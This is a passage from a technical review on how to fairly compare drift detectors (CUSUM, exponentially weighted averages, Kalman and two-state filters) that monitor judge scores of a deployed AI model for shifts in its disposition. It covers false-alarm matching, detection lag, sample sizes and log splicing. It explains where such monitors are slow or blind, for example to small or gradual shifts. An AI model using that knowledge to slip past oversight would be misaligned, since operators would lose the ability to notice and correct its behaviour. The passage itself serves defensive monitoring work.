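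### Near-ties and unequal false-alarm rates

Simulations with known change dates are a more relevant test, but they often compare detectors at different false-alarm rates. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) generated artificial scores for a safety classifier and replaced a share of them with scores from a shifted distribution. With 12% of the scores replaced, a CUSUM detected the change after 88 steps and an exponentially weighted average after 97. With 4% replaced, the average took 917 steps and the CUSUM 931. But the CUSUM raised false alarms on 6% of the unchanged streams and the average on 4%, so the CUSUM's small lead with 12% replaced may simply reflect a more sensitive setting.

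Detectors can perform very differently once their false-alarm rates are matched. *What Changed?* (2026) tested several detectors first at their software's default settings and then at settings that gave no false alarms on unchanged data. DDM and EDDM had no such setting within the range tried. The Page–Hinkley test had one, but at that threshold it missed every change in a standard artificial data stream. Similarly, in Li's test of judges, the rolling z-test that seemed fastest raised false alarms in most of the unchanged streams.

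No published study seems to have compared how long a filter and a trend line take to detect changes in real deployment logs with known change dates. Liu's forecasts are the closest thing to such a comparison on production data.

### A fair test

A fair test would give every method the same stream of judge scores. The methods should include a rolling mean, an exponentially weighted average, a CUSUM, a two-state filter and a Kalman filter. The operator would tune them all on an earlier part of the log, because fitting a filter to data from after the change would give it information about the change it is meant to detect.

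The next step is to set each threshold so that all the methods have the same false-alarm rate on a separate stretch of normal log. This takes a lot of data. With an average run length of 100,000 replies, a million normal replies contain only about ten false alarms, so the estimated rate could easily be off by a third. Şenol, who set his thresholds on conversations without scheduled changes, shows that a detector that raises no alarm in 12 unchanged streams could still have a false-alarm rate as high as 22% per stream. By the same formula, the operator would need 59 unchanged streams without an alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%. The operator could produce more streams by resampling whole sessions from a long normal period.

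Real updates provide the change dates, once labelled replies confirm that the disposition shifted. But a single incident can't rank two detectors, because the lag depends too much on chance. In the running example, the CUSUM's lag averages 245 replies, with a standard deviation of roughly 170. If each method ran on different streams, the operator would need about 700 streams per method to reliably detect a 10% difference in average lag. Running both methods on the same streams reduces that number, because a lucky cluster of cases shortens both lags.

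An operator can create many trials from one real update by splicing logs. Each trial starts with sessions from the old version and switches to sessions from the new one at a random point. Mixing in a growing share of new sessions imitates a gradual rollout. Splicing whole sessions preserves the dependence within each session. The old and new sessions need the same traffic mix, or the detectors may respond to a change in users instead of a change in the model.

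The results should include the share of shifts each method caught and its average lag, since a detector that catches only obvious shifts can look fast. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) plots each detector's false-alarm rate against its detection rate, making it easy to see when higher sensitivity comes with more false alarms. The operator should also report sudden, gradual and temporary shifts separately, because a rolling mean tuned for one may do badly on another.

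The comparison also needs to account for extra information, as it does for false alarms. If the filter uses the update dates and the trend line doesn't, the dates alone may explain the filter's shorter lag. The operator can separate the effect of the dates from that of the filter by running every method with and without them. The trend line also needs the same combination of scores and the same correction for traffic volume as the filter.

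Some streams should contain a change in the users or the judge but no shift in disposition. In *What Changed?*, every error-monitoring detector that could be set to give no false alarms on unchanged data still raised an alarm when only the inputs had changed. A filter with separate emission probabilities for each kind of request might avoid this mistake, but so might a separate trend line for each kind.
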